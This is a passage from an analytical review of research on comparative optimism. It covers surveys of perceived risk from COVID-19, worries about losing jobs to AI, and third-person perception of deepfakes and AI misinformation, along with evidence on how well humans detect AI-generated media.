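Real differences in exposure could also partly explain why people rated themselves safer than average. During the third survey, Italy, France and the UK were in lockdown and Switzerland had imposed restrictions. About 70% of people were staying at home and 30% were still travelling to work. Those at home could truthfully say that their risk was lower than average, and their share of the population would have been about the same as the share who said so. Across the three surveys, 52% of people with jobs rated themselves safer,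 compared with 58% of retired people and 65% of unemployed people.

But nobody checked whether the people who rated themselves safer were the ones staying at home. The researchers suggest several other explanations, none of which the surveys tested. Most participants knew nobody who had caught the virus, so they may have judged their own risk by what had happened to friends and family, and everyone else's risk by the news. They could see their own precautions but not other people's, and the media reported people breaking the rules. Fear may also have led some to tell themselves that others were in more danger.

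### A year with 120 programmers

Izydorczak and colleagues followed a much smaller group for much longer. They surveyed 120 people in Wrocław, Poland, who all worked in computer programming for the same company, on 16 dates between March 2020 and March 2021, and nobody dropped out. Each time, participants rated how likely they were to catch the virus and how likely "an average person of your age and gender" was to catch it, on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 11 (absolutely certain).

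Over the year, their risk ratings averaged 4.77 for themselves and 6.18 for the other person. The gap never reversed, but it was not reliable on three dates. The first was just before Poland's first confirmed case, when people thought the virus was unlikely to reach anybody. The others were in April and May 2020, and the combined ratings for oneself and others were highest in May. Participants rated the two risks the same in half of all cases, rated their own lower in 36%, and rated it higher in 13%.

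The researchers then looked for what made the gap grow or shrink. Daily cases and deaths had almost nothing to do with it, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.07. Government restrictions mattered more:

| Government policy | Own risk | Average person's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easing restrictions | 5.60 | 6.67 | 1.07 |
| Tightening restrictions | 4.56 | 6.33 | 1.76 |

When the government tightened the rules, people felt safer, and most of the change was in how they rated their own risk. The new rules may have frightened people, who then looked for comfort, or made them more aware of their own precautions. Izydorczak and colleagues think both may be true, but their study can't separate the two explanations.

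A simpler possibility is that the programmers really were safer. They worked online for most of the year, while many people their age had to go out to work. Tighter rules may also have protected the programmers more than a nurse or a bus driver. When Google's phone data showed residents of the area spending more time at home, the programmers rated the risk higher for themselves and for others, but the gap between the two ratings did not reliably change. This counts somewhat against the idea that they felt safer because they stayed at home, but the data covered the whole area and couldn't show how much time the programmers themselves spent at home.

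### Classmates, Norwegians and patients in Texas

Dolinski and colleagues compared people whose exposure was more equal. In March 2020, they asked students at the University of Opole, in Poland, to rate their own risk of catching the virus and that of the average student of their sex in their class, again on a scale from 1 to 11. They asked three times in nine days, starting just before Poland's first confirmed case, and analysed the answers of the 171 students who took part every time.

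Men rated their own risk lower in all three surveys, by between 0.7 and 1 point. For women, the gap was too small to be reliable in the first survey and was about 0.4 points in the other two. These students had no obvious reason to be safer than their classmates. The researchers surveyed them during classes and left out students who had missed a session, so the rest were, if anything, mixing with more people at the university than the absentees. They may have had other reasons to feel safe, such as living with fewer people, but real differences in exposure are a weaker explanation here than for the programmers.

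The largest single sample came from Norway, where Sætrevik and Bjørkheim (2022), in *Motivational factors were more important than perceived risk or optimism for compliance*, analysed the answers of 4,083 adults in the second half of March 2020, shortly after the country had introduced severe restrictions. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their own risk of infection during 2020 at 2.91 on average, and an average adult's at 3.42. They report a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (*d* = 0.42), a medium-sized effect. People who were more optimistic about coping with the pandemic showed a larger gap, though optimism explained only about 10% of the variation.

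The Norwegian survey asked about most of a year rather than the coming weeks. It ran only once, so it can't show whether the gap grew or shrank. People over 59 and people with a university education were overrepresented. If retired people and office workers could stay at home more easily than the average adult, some of the gap probably reflected a real difference in risk.

The same respondents rated the risk that the pandemic would greatly change their everyday life at 3.58, well above their risk of infection. They also worried more that someone in their family would catch the virus (3.74) than that they would catch it themselves (2.74). This isn't necessarily a self-other gap, because "someone in my family" can mean any of several people, as can "someone in your city" in the Polish survey about AI.

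*Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* (Gassen, Nowak and colleagues, 2021) calculated how vulnerable 492 people in a Texas county were to severe illness from their health and other characteristics. The more vulnerable people knew they would probably become more seriously ill if they caught the virus, yet they thought they were less likely to catch it, even after the researchers allowed for household size and possible exposure at work.

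Gassen and colleagues interpret this as unrealistic optimism. As with the chronically ill Europeans mentioned earlier, vulnerable people may have judged their risk correctly if they took more care to avoid infection, but the researchers found that they did not generally behave differently from others during the local stay-at-home order.

### Nuclear war

People would have less reason to think they would escape an all-out nuclear war while others died. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research on how people viewed this threat in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987). The typical person in her review thought a nuclear war was unlikely, did not expect to survive one and seldom worried about it.

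These are separate beliefs, and none of them is a self-other gap. A person's chance of dying in a nuclear war is the chance that one happens multiplied by her chance of dying if it does. If she puts these at 5% and 90%, her estimated risk is 4.5%. If she thinks the average person would have a 95% chance of dying in the war, her estimate for that person is 4.75%, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point. Even if she were certain that she would survive and everyone else would die, the gap couldn't be larger than 5 points, because she gives the war itself only a 5% chance.

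She can therefore feel fairly safe without feeling safer than anyone else. How often she thinks or worries about the war is also separate from how likely she considers it. Someone who rarely thinks about it may still give it a high probability when a researcher asks.

### What the disasters had in common

The disasters differed in how much control people had, whether they could see the danger, whether they had experienced it before and how evenly it threatened them. The descriptions below are rough judgments, because no researcher measured all four across these disasters.

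| Danger | Own risk compared with others' | Control | Visibility | Prior experience | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Higher | Little | Invisible | Almost none | Fairly even within a city |
| Northridge earthquake | About the same | Little | Felt by everyone nearby | The recent earthquake | Fairly even within a city |
| Terrorism after 2001 | Much lower | Little | Seen mostly on television | Little for most people | Very uneven |
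| COVID-19 | Usually lower | Some | Invisible | Little at first | Uneven, especially in lockdown |
| Nuclear war | Not compared in Fiske's main findings | Almost none | Imagined | Almost none | Fairly even in an all-out war |

People's control over a threat explains only part of the pattern. Dolinski and colleagues use it to explain why students were pessimistic after Chernobyl but optimistic about COVID-19, when they could wash their hands and avoid crowds. But most Americans could do little about terrorism in 2001, and they still rated their own risk far below other people's. Visibility explains even less, because radiation and the coronavirus are both invisible and people responded to them in opposite ways.

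The evidence for prior experience is better, since the students in Los Angeles felt no safer than others from earthquakes but still felt safer from floods. However, earthquakes and floods differ in other ways, and the study did not experimentally vary the students' experience of either. Izydorczak and colleagues conjecture that their results differed from Helweg-Larsen's because everyone in the area experiences an earthquake, whereas not everyone catches a virus.

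Of the possible explanations, how evenly the danger threatened people fits these cases best. People felt safer than others when some were clearly more exposed, but felt equally at risk or more at risk when everyone in the same place faced much the same danger. The Opole students are a partial exception, because they felt somewhat safer than classmates who sat in the same lecture rooms. No study tested this explanation directly, and the cases also differed in country, timing and the question asked.

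When a disaster threatens some people more than others, a likely victim is easier to imagine, such as a New Yorker in 2001 or a bus driver in 2020. This could also lead people to rate their own risk below other people's, even when that judgment is inaccurate.

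## Losing a job to AI

In December 2025, about 10% of American workers worried that they would lose their own job to AI, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce to their industry. Bracha, Hagler and Tang (2026) report these figures in *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, using questions added to a monthly online survey of about 1,300 household heads. They conclude that many workers thought their own job was secure but expected some disruption around them.

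A person can be right both to expect AI layoffs in her industry and to think her own job is probably safe. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 accountants and AI leads to 50 layoffs. All 1,000 would be right to expect layoffs in their industry, but 950 of them would keep their jobs. If nobody can tell beforehand who will be laid off, each accountant has a 5% chance of losing her job. If 10% of them worried about their own jobs, 100 people would be worried, twice the number laid off.

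An industry can also shrink without anyone losing a job. If 60 of the accountants retire and their firms hire only 10 replacements, there will be 50 fewer accountants.

The answers would be hard to reconcile only if workers expected very large job losses. If they all thought that half the jobs in their industry would soon disappear, their own chances of losing a job should average about 50%, and it would be odd for only one in ten to worry. Bracha and colleagues didn't ask how many jobs people expected to disappear, so nobody can make this comparison.

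Worry about losing a job can depend on more than the probability of losing it. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted those who answered 4 or 5. An accountant with a 10% risk and a large mortgage might choose 5, while a colleague with the same risk who retires next spring might choose 1.

The change over time is easier to interpret because the researchers had asked about the same worry a year earlier. In December 2024, 5% of workers worried about losing their job to AI (Bracha and Tang, 2025, *Shaping the Future of Work*), and that share roughly doubled over the next year. Among people with doctorates it rose from zero to 14%, although the survey includes few of them.

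In 2025, workers in consumer services, which include finance and information, were the most likely to worry about their own job (23%), followed by those in leisure services such as hotels and restaurants (21%) and services to firms (15%). In education, 2% worried about their own job and 30% expected layoffs or fewer workers. In trade, manufacturing and transport, the figures were 3% and 65%.

Denial is not the only possible explanation for such a wide gap. This category groups shops, factories and lorries together, so a lorry driver who expects supermarkets to need fewer cashiers can expect job losses in "her industry" without thinking her own job is in danger. Many workers also expected AI to create new positions, including 54% of those in services to firms, so some may have expected to move into one.

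Workers who had benefited a lot from AI worried less about losing their job than those who had benefited only a little. Bracha and colleagues asked people with some exposure to AI at work whether they agreed that it made them more productive, and adjusted the results for differences such as age, industry and income. An estimated 6% of those who strongly disagreed worried about losing their job, compared with 21% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed and 6% of those who strongly agreed. The researchers suggest that those who strongly disagreed do work that is hard to combine with AI, and that those who strongly agreed feel secure because they have made AI useful to their employers.

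This fits the idea that people feel safer when they think skill protects them. It doesn't test whether they feel safer than their colleagues, because the survey had no question about colleagues' risk. The most enthusiastic group was also only 6% of the people in this analysis, or fewer than 80 respondents.

### What other surveys asked

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In the survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose more among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

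Pew asked about the whole country over 20 years, so a loss of one job in a hundred would be enough to make this 71% right. Some of Pew's respondents were also retired and had no job to lose. The gap between the 71% and the 10% who worried about their own job therefore does not by itself show that Americans are fooling themselves.

Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, Dixon (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed adults that he commissioned in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% had received a promotion they thought was related to AI. Dixon, a sociologist who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised by how few had lost a job. His results have not yet been peer reviewed.

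Everyone in his sample had a job, so he missed people who had lost one and not found another. That omission probably doesn't hide an enormous number. The unemployment rate in July was 4.1%, so in a workforce of 1,000 people about 41 were unemployed and 959 employed. If 3% of the employed had lost a job to AI, that makes 29 people. Even if AI had put all 41 of the unemployed out of work, the total would be 70, or 7%. (This leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and Dixon notes that the workforce was shrinking.)

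For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. For that to come true, workers would have to lose jobs to AI more than ten times as fast as Dixon's respondents say they have since 2023.

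The answers were very uneven. Among people who didn't use AI at work, the mean estimate was 18%, but 53% put their risk below 5%. The other 47% must therefore have averaged between about 33% and 38%.

People may not have really meant 20%, partly because guesses about uncommon events tend to be too high. Hartley and colleagues also report that American workers in 2024 gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year, though elsewhere the paper gives this figure as 16–18%. A risk of 13% a year is about 24% over two years, so a 20% risk from AI alone would account for about four-fifths of all the job loss that people expected. Workers may have become more pessimistic since 2024, or naming a single frightening cause in the question may produce a higher number.

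In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He found that 37% of those with jobs thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. Office and professional workers were more likely to think so (40%) than manual and service workers (29%).

Depending on the question, then, the share of workers who seem to feel threatened is quite small or more than a third:

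| Survey | Question about one's own job | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracha and colleagues | Worried about losing it to AI | None named | 10% |
| Hartley and colleagues | Probability of losing it to generative AI | Next two years | 20% on average |
| Jacobs | AI at least somewhat likely to replace it | Next ten years | 37% |
| Dixon | Has lost one to AI | Since 2023 | 3% |

These answers are consistent. If 90 workers put their risk at 14% and 10 put theirs at 75%, the average is about 20%, but perhaps only the 10 would call themselves worried. Someone who puts her risk at 14% over two years might also reasonably think that AI is "somewhat likely" to replace her within ten years.

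Jacobs also compared how threatening workers thought AI was to themselves and to society. Workers in Britain and the United States rated the threat to society higher, as in the American polls described earlier, but those in Denmark and especially India rated the threat to themselves higher.

His two ratings are not very comparable, though. The personal rating averages four questions. Two are about the respondent's industry, and one is partly about whether AI will change her job significantly, which she may welcome. The societal rating includes the economy and national politics. The Indian respondents, whom he surveyed online, were also far from typical of their country, since 77% had a university degree. An Indian software engineer, for example, may well be right that AI threatens her more than it threatens most Indians.

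None of these surveys asked people about their own job and a comparable person's job in the same words, so none measured a self-other gap. *Other People's Problems*, a sociology project presented in August 2026, asks people in the music industry about their own jobs and their colleagues', and undergraduates about AI's threat to their own academic skills and their peers'. The researchers expect both groups to think they are safer than their colleagues or peers, which they call "comparative AI optimism". They were still collecting data and have reported only that early results support the hypothesis, without giving figures.

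### How closely the two worries go together

George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a policy research organisation in Washington, accepts in *Substance or Spectacle?* (2026) that nobody knows workers' true risk from AI, so the gap between their personal and general worry can't show whether they are biased. He asks instead whether people who use AI a lot connect the two worries more closely than people who don't.

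Ford's data come from a Pew survey of 11,004 adults in December 2022. The original report, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), found that 62% of adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, while 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford excluded people without jobs and those who were unsure. Among the roughly 5,100 who remained, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% expected one on themselves.

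He then fitted a line that predicts each worker's answer about herself from her answer about workers generally. Leaving out the adjustments for age, industry and so on, it is

personal impact = *a* + *θ* × impact on workers.

Both answers count as 1 for "major" and 0 otherwise. This makes the slope *θ*, which Ford calls the translation rate, a difference between two shares. It is the share expecting a major impact on themselves among workers who expect one on workers generally, minus the same share among workers who don't. Here are the shares he estimated:

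| | Light AI users | Heavy AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a major impact on workers | 49% | 59% |
| Don't expect a major impact on workers | 9% | 9% |
| Slope | 0.40 | 0.50 |

(In one passage Ford gives the translation rates as 0.49 and 0.59, but those are the shares in the top row.)

The slope would be 1 if everyone who expected a major impact on workers also expected one on themselves, and nobody else did. A major impact on workers in general may not reach every worker, so a lower slope isn't necessarily a sign of self-deception.

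Imagine 1,000 workers who disagree about AI. 700 think it will have a major impact and transform half of all jobs, and 350 of them correctly place their own job in that half. The other 300 think it will transform only one job in ten, and 30 of them place their own job in that tenth. The slope is 350/700 − 30/300 = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the same as for Ford's light users. In total, 380 workers, or 38%, expect a major impact on themselves, which is also close to the real figure. Yet none of these workers is unduly optimistic about their own job compared with other people's, because in each group the share who expect their own job to be transformed equals the share of all jobs the group expects AI to transform.

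Ford makes the point in general terms. The slope of such a line is

*θ* = Cov(personal, general) / Var(general),

where the covariance on top measures how far the two answers rise and fall together, and the variance below measures how much people disagree about workers generally. A worker's view of the whole economy depends partly on what she reads, which says little about her own job. Even if she judges her own risk perfectly, the two answers will go together only loosely and the slope will be below 1.

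### Why heavy users connect them more

Ford considers three possibilities. Using AI could make the threat more concrete, because a worker who has watched AI do part of her job finds it easier to imagine losing it. He calls this salience, and it would raise the slope. Using AI could also give a worker who wants to believe that it can't replace her comforting evidence, such as the mistakes it makes. That would lower the slope. And if people have a fixed tendency to think themselves safer than others, using AI should make no difference.

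The slope was about 0.10 higher among heavy users, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Ford had reweighted the light users to match the heavy users in age, income, industry and other characteristics. The result hardly changed when he let each characteristic have its own effect on the slope. He concludes that familiarity makes the threat feel personal.

Ford argues against the alternative explanation that heavy users have jobs AI is more likely to affect. Heavy users work in every industry, and more exposed jobs should have raised personal concern even among workers who didn't expect AI to have a major impact on workers generally. In that group, 9% of light users and 9% of heavy users expected a major impact on themselves.

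The second reply isn't very convincing. An exposed job is at risk only if AI has a major impact. A programmer who thinks AI is a fad won't expect it to transform programming, however much code it could write in theory. One who thinks AI will transform work will expect to be among the first affected. In the example of 1,000 workers, suppose the heavy users' jobs are a little more exposed, so that a major impact would reach 60% of them instead of 50%. Their slope then rises from 0.4 to 0.5 without any change in how they think. Ford acknowledges that he can't separate this explanation from salience without better data on the tasks people do.

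Nobody randomly assigned people to use AI, so causation may also run in the other direction. A worker who already sees how AI could change her job has more reason to try it. Heavy users may also reassure themselves despite the higher slope, if using AI worries them more than the reassurance calms them.

Another problem is what "use" meant in this survey. Pew ran it from 12 to 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. About 35% of Ford's workers counted as heavy users, meaning that they used AI at least several times a day, but few of them can have been using chatbots that often. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* describes people who "report frequent interaction with AI". If Ford's measure comes from the same question, it may include people who had noticed that AI chose their music or filtered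 their email, which wouldn't have taught them much about whether AI could do their job.

Ford also writes of "concern", but Pew asked about a major impact, which can be good. Rainie and colleagues found that 15% of adults expected AI at work to hurt them more than help them, and 16% expected the opposite. Since 28% expected a major impact on themselves, at least 13% of adults must have expected one without expecting to be worse off overall.

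More recent data support part of his conclusion. Hartley and colleagues asked people directly how likely they were to lose their jobs to generative AI. Those who used it at work put the chance at 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among users, an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a risk estimate about 3 percentage points higher, even among people in the same broad occupational group. Workers who felt more at risk were more likely to use AI for programming or mathematics, while those who felt less at risk were more likely to use it for writing.

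But in the Boston Fed survey, the workers whom AI had made most productive were among the least worried, so using AI does not always make workers feel more threatened. People's experience with AI probably affects their worry more than how often they use it.

Ford also predicts that the gap will close as the rest of the workforce comes to use AI as much as the heavy users do. A single survey can't show this. Light users may have jobs that will never require much AI, and some of them will be right to feel safe. His other results suggest that people take their circumstances into account. At a given level of general concern, workers over 64 were 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves, as one would expect over 20 years. Workers in information technology were 16 points more likely to expect one than workers in hospitality.

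### German workers and what machines can do

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) compared what workers in Germany believed about the automatability of their occupations with an outside measure. The measure comes from the Job-Futuromat, a website run by the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. It lists the core tasks of each occupation and gives the percentage that experts estimate existing technology could do without human help. The figure is 0% for social workers and 100% for administrative employees.

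In May and June 2022, Lergetporer and colleagues asked 3,012 employed people what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation could be automated. Their answers were more than 5 percentage points below the experts' figure in 67.5% of cases, more than 5 points above it in 21.4%, and within 5 points of it in 11.1%.

| Automatability of the occupation | Typical worker's estimate | Typical expert score |
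|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% or higher | 30% | 75% |

"Typical" here means the median. The correlation between workers' estimates and the scores was only 0.2. Workers in highly automatable occupations were furthest off, mainly because they gave nearly the same answers as everyone else. They were also slightly less confident in their answers, so some may have suspected that they were guessing.

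Ignorance about which occupations are easiest to automate can't explain the whole result. People who knew nothing about their own occupation but had a good idea of the average would all have answered about 51%, the mean score in the sample, which is too low for those in automatable occupations and too high for the others. But the typical answers in both groups were far below 51%.

This is some of the best evidence that workers underestimate automation, but they weren't underestimating their own risk compared with other people's. The question was about everyone in the occupation, so if the experts were right, a bank clerk who answered 30% was too low about her colleagues as well as herself. She may not have known what machines could do in 2022. If nurses gave equally low answers about bank clerks, wishful thinking about one's own occupation would be an unlikely explanation.

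The researchers told a random half of the workers their occupation's score. This made them more willing to take further training and raised their concern about their professional future by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The rise may have been small because workers didn't fully believe the score, or because they didn't think that an automatable task meant a lost job.

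If they thought the latter, they had a point. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how German employers plan for AI, warns that a Job-Futuromat score measures what is technically feasible and doesn't predict job loss. Whether firms automate also depends on regulation, how they organise work, and demand. A firm with four bookkeepers whose tasks are 75% automatable might dismiss three of them. It might also keep all four and take on more clients, or dismiss all four for a reason unrelated to automation, such as losing its largest client.

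The scores also reflect the technology of 2019, and the survey took place before ChatGPT. Experts would probably score writing and programming higher today. The scores are calculated as if workers spent equal time on each core task, so an administrative employee who spends most of her day calming angry callers may know better than the experts how much of her job a machine could do.

### What the employment figures can and can't settle

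Researchers can also check workers' fears against what has happened to jobs. Hartley and colleagues used a score for how much language models could speed up the tasks in each occupation, and looked at whether job advertisements and layoffs changed more in high-scoring occupations after the release of ChatGPT.

The researchers converted the scores into the share of workers expected to use AI. For every additional 10 percentage points of expected use, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month, normally around 1.1%, rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, and they write that workers' fears "are not borne out".

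The margins of error are wide enough that Hartley and colleagues can rule out only increases in monthly unemployment of more than 0.37 points, a third of the normal rate. An extra 0.37 points every month for two years would put nearly 9 in 100 workers out of a job, at least for a time. The data therefore show no sign of mass layoffs, but they don't rule out losses that those workers would consider serious.

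The result also depends somewhat on the exposure score used. With a score from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, job advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11% for the same difference in expected use. Hartley and colleagues give this result less weight because the score is based largely on where people actually use AI, and firms may adopt AI faster in occupations where they already want to cut costs. Their caution is reasonable, but "exposed" can mean different things depending on the score.

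An average across all workers can also hide losses among a few. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement, but that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. If one in ten workers in an occupation is that young, a 19% shortfall among them lowers the occupation's total employment by only about 2%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss.

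Such a shortfall may come from firms hiring fewer beginners. In that case, a 45-year-old accountant can be right to feel secure while a graduate can't find her first accounting job. Surveys that ask only employed people whether they fear losing a job would miss the graduate.

It is also hard to tell how much of any change AI caused. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise before ChatGPT's release. If so, part of any later increase may have another cause. Hartley and colleagues found no such early divergence in the monthly movement of workers out of jobs. The two papers measure different things, so both could be right, but a researcher's conclusion about AI could depend heavily on which one they used.

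Above all, the employment figures can't show that workers' fears are wrong, because the fears are about a later period. The layoff data in Hartley and colleagues' study end in November 2025, and the data on job advertisements end in February 2025. Workers who didn't use AI first answered the question about losing their job in March 2026, and it covered the next two years. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they can't tell whether workers are misreading their experience with AI or correctly predicting losses that haven't happened yet.

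Lergetporer and colleagues found German workers who seemed too relaxed, while Hartley and colleagues found American workers who seemed too worried. These findings are compatible because the German workers estimated what machines could do in their occupation, and the American workers estimated their own chance of losing a job. A bookkeeper could easily underestimate how many of her tasks software can do, yet expect her employer to act on it sooner than it will. The two-year forecasts from March 2026 could be checked in March 2028 by asking the same people whether they still have their jobs.

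## Being misled by AI or losing the skill to judge

People seldom notice when a fake video or a chatbot has misled them, so they have little evidence for judging their own risk of epistemic harm.

The evidence they do have makes them seem better at spotting fakes than they are. Say the accountant comes across 20 fake videos in a year, recognizes 12 and believes the other 8. She doesn't know those 8 were fake, so as far as she knows she has caught every one. Then her uncle shares a fake that she recognizes. She now knows about her own successes and his failure, and may conclude that he is easier to fool even if he is exactly as good at spotting fakes as she is. She could conclude this without wanting to feel superior.

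### Influence on oneself and on others

Third-person perception is the belief that a message influences other people more than oneself. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, W. Phillips Davison (1983) proposed that most people hold this belief about persuasive messages in the mass media, and supported the idea with several small experiments. He added that the belief can have consequences. For example, a censor may ban a film because he expects it to corrupt the audience, even though he has watched it himself without feeling corrupted.

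*The Third Person Effect*, a blog post that quotes Davison's article, describes two surveys that the Opinion Research Corporation ran in the United States in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes toward Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. These answers may be consistent, because if even one person in ten had changed their mind, a respondent whose own attitude had stayed the same could correctly say that other people's had changed.

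Researchers usually measure third-person perception indirectly, by asking people separately how much a message influences them and how much it influences others. Some of the errors that affect measures of comparative optimism could therefore affect this measure too. *Not All Perceptual Gaps Were Created Equal* (2018) attributes the gap between the two answers to mistakes people make when they compare themselves with others, partly because they know more about themselves. That would make the gap closely related to egocentrism.

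Comparative optimism is a belief about how likely an event is, while third-person perception is a belief about how much a message influences people. The accountant might think that she and the average person each have a 60% chance of seeing a fake video of a politician this year. She might also think that, having seen one, she would have a 10% chance of believing it and the average person a 40% chance. By her estimates, she then has a 6% chance of being misled (0.6 × 0.1) and the average person has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4), and the difference comes entirely from how likely she thinks each of them is to believe the video.

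People who show one of these tendencies don't necessarily show the other. *Reconsidering the Relationship Between the Third-Person Perception and Optimistic Bias* (2007) reports a survey of 1,107 college students in Taiwan about bird flu news. The students as a group showed both tendencies, but the two were unrelated. That makes sense for bird flu, because a virus can infect people whatever they think of the news about it. The two may be more closely linked for fake videos, which do much of their harm by convincing the people who watch them.

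In *Third-Person Effects on the Perceptions of Deepfake Harms Among Seniors*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 153 people aged 55 and over about deepfakes, which are realistic media made or altered with AI. Participants thought others were much more likely than themselves to encounter physical, financial, emotional, societal and relational harm. Huang and colleagues call this a third-person effect, but believing that one is less likely than others to encounter harm is comparative optimism. Of the five kinds of harm, participants felt most susceptible to societal harm, which is probably the one they could do least to avoid by being careful.

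### Deepfakes and the people they influence

Few researchers have studied third-person perception of deepfakes. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *Support for deepfake regulation*, name Ahmed's 2023 research in the United States and Singapore as an exception. In all three of Ahmed's studies, participants thought deepfakes influenced others more than themselves. Participants also thought they were better than others at telling deepfakes from real material.

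In the third study, participants took a detection test. The gap between how safe they felt and how safe they thought others were did not predict their scores, which suggests that those who felt much safer were not reporting a real skill. The gap was larger among people with high cognitive ability, who may have assumed that their intelligence would protect them.

This is better evidence of a mistake than the gap alone, although recognizing a fake isn't quite the same as resisting its influence. A voter may believe a fake video of a politician she already dislikes and vote as she had planned, while another voter may recognize the fake and still think slightly less of the politician.

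Vogler and colleagues surveyed 1,361 people in the German- and French-speaking parts of Switzerland in September 2023. On average, respondents rated the influence of deepfakes at 3.53 on their own opinions and 4.70 on the opinions of the Swiss population. The difference of 1.17 points is 0.77 standard deviations (*d*), compared with 0.42 for the Norwegians who rated their risk of catching COVID-19.

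As in 1945, part of the gap may come from asking about people as a group. If a deepfake changes the minds of 10 voters in 100, the other 90 can truthfully say it influenced the population's opinion but not their own. A question about "the average Swiss person" would have been easier to compare with the question about oneself.

The survey also measured support for regulation by averaging respondents' answers about a general ban, a legal framework for prohibiting deepfakes, regulation by the state and self-regulation by platforms. People who thought deepfakes had more influence on others were slightly more supportive (β = 0.07). A respondent one standard deviation above average in perceived influence on others was only 0.07 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point, above average in support. The perceived risk to journalism (0.27) and to the economy (0.25) predicted support much better.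 The perceived risk to oneself predicted it only weakly (0.08), and the perceived risk to politics did not predict it.

The figure of 0.07 may understate the role of perceived influence, because Vogler and colleagues held perceived risks constant when they calculated it. Someone who thinks deepfakes easily sway other people will probably also think deepfakes endanger journalism, so some of the effect of the first belief may be attributed to the second. But the result shows only that people favour regulation slightly more when they think others are susceptible, not that they favour it because they feel safe themselves.

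Vogler and colleagues had also expected the strongest support from people who thought deepfakes influenced both themselves and others, but they found no reliable sign of this overall. An unplanned analysis suggested that it might be true of women, though the pattern was inconsistent. The reason may be that deepfake pornography mostly targets women, but the survey had asked about influence on opinions.

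### People who admit that AI could mislead them

Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, analysed 726 questionnaires and concluded that people recognize that AI-generated misinformation easily influences them as well as others. Those who saw more influence on themselves and others were more inclined to take corrective action against misinformation, but no more inclined to favour restricting it.

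This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that people think they are immune. It is compatible with a self-other gap, however, because someone can rate the influence on herself at 5 out of 7 and the influence on others at 6. In *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study of three countries, participants acknowledged that AI-generated content could mislead them but still thought other people were more vulnerable. Fu and Li's result can't by itself establish that the gap has closed, because people may have raised both ratings.

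Some people who feel safer than others may be right. Hao, Pulido and Song (2025) asked 317 older adults in China about sharing misinformation on the messaging service WeChat. The gap between how they saw themselves and how they saw others was larger among those with better fact-checking habits, who presumably do share less misinformation.

*Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (Chen and Chiu, 2026) reports a similar result, but one that may reflect overconfidence rather than skill. In this experiment on AI-generated health misinformation, people tended to think that others were more easily influenced than they were. This gap was larger among people who knew more about AI and among those who were more confident that they could verify information. It was smaller when the messages were mentally demanding to judge, perhaps because people who struggle with a task find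 it harder to believe that they are unusually good at it. Chen and Chiu then gave participants one of three short lessons. The lessons, especially one that exposed people to weakened forms of emotional manipulation, narrowed the gap and improved detection. If the gap had reflected real skill, people who became better at the task might have been expected to feel further ahead of others, but they seem instead to have learned how difficult it was.

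### How well people recognize fakes

Most people are not much better than a coin toss at recognizing AI-generated media. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants:

| Type of media | Average accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |
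| All types | 56% | 49–62% |

All these ranges include 50%, the score people would get by guessing if half the items were fake. A more recent meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still images of faces. It combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, reliably above chance. The two reviews differ on whether people do better than guessing, but their averages are almost the same. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, which reviews 30 studies of text, images and voices, also found that accuracy was generally close to chance.

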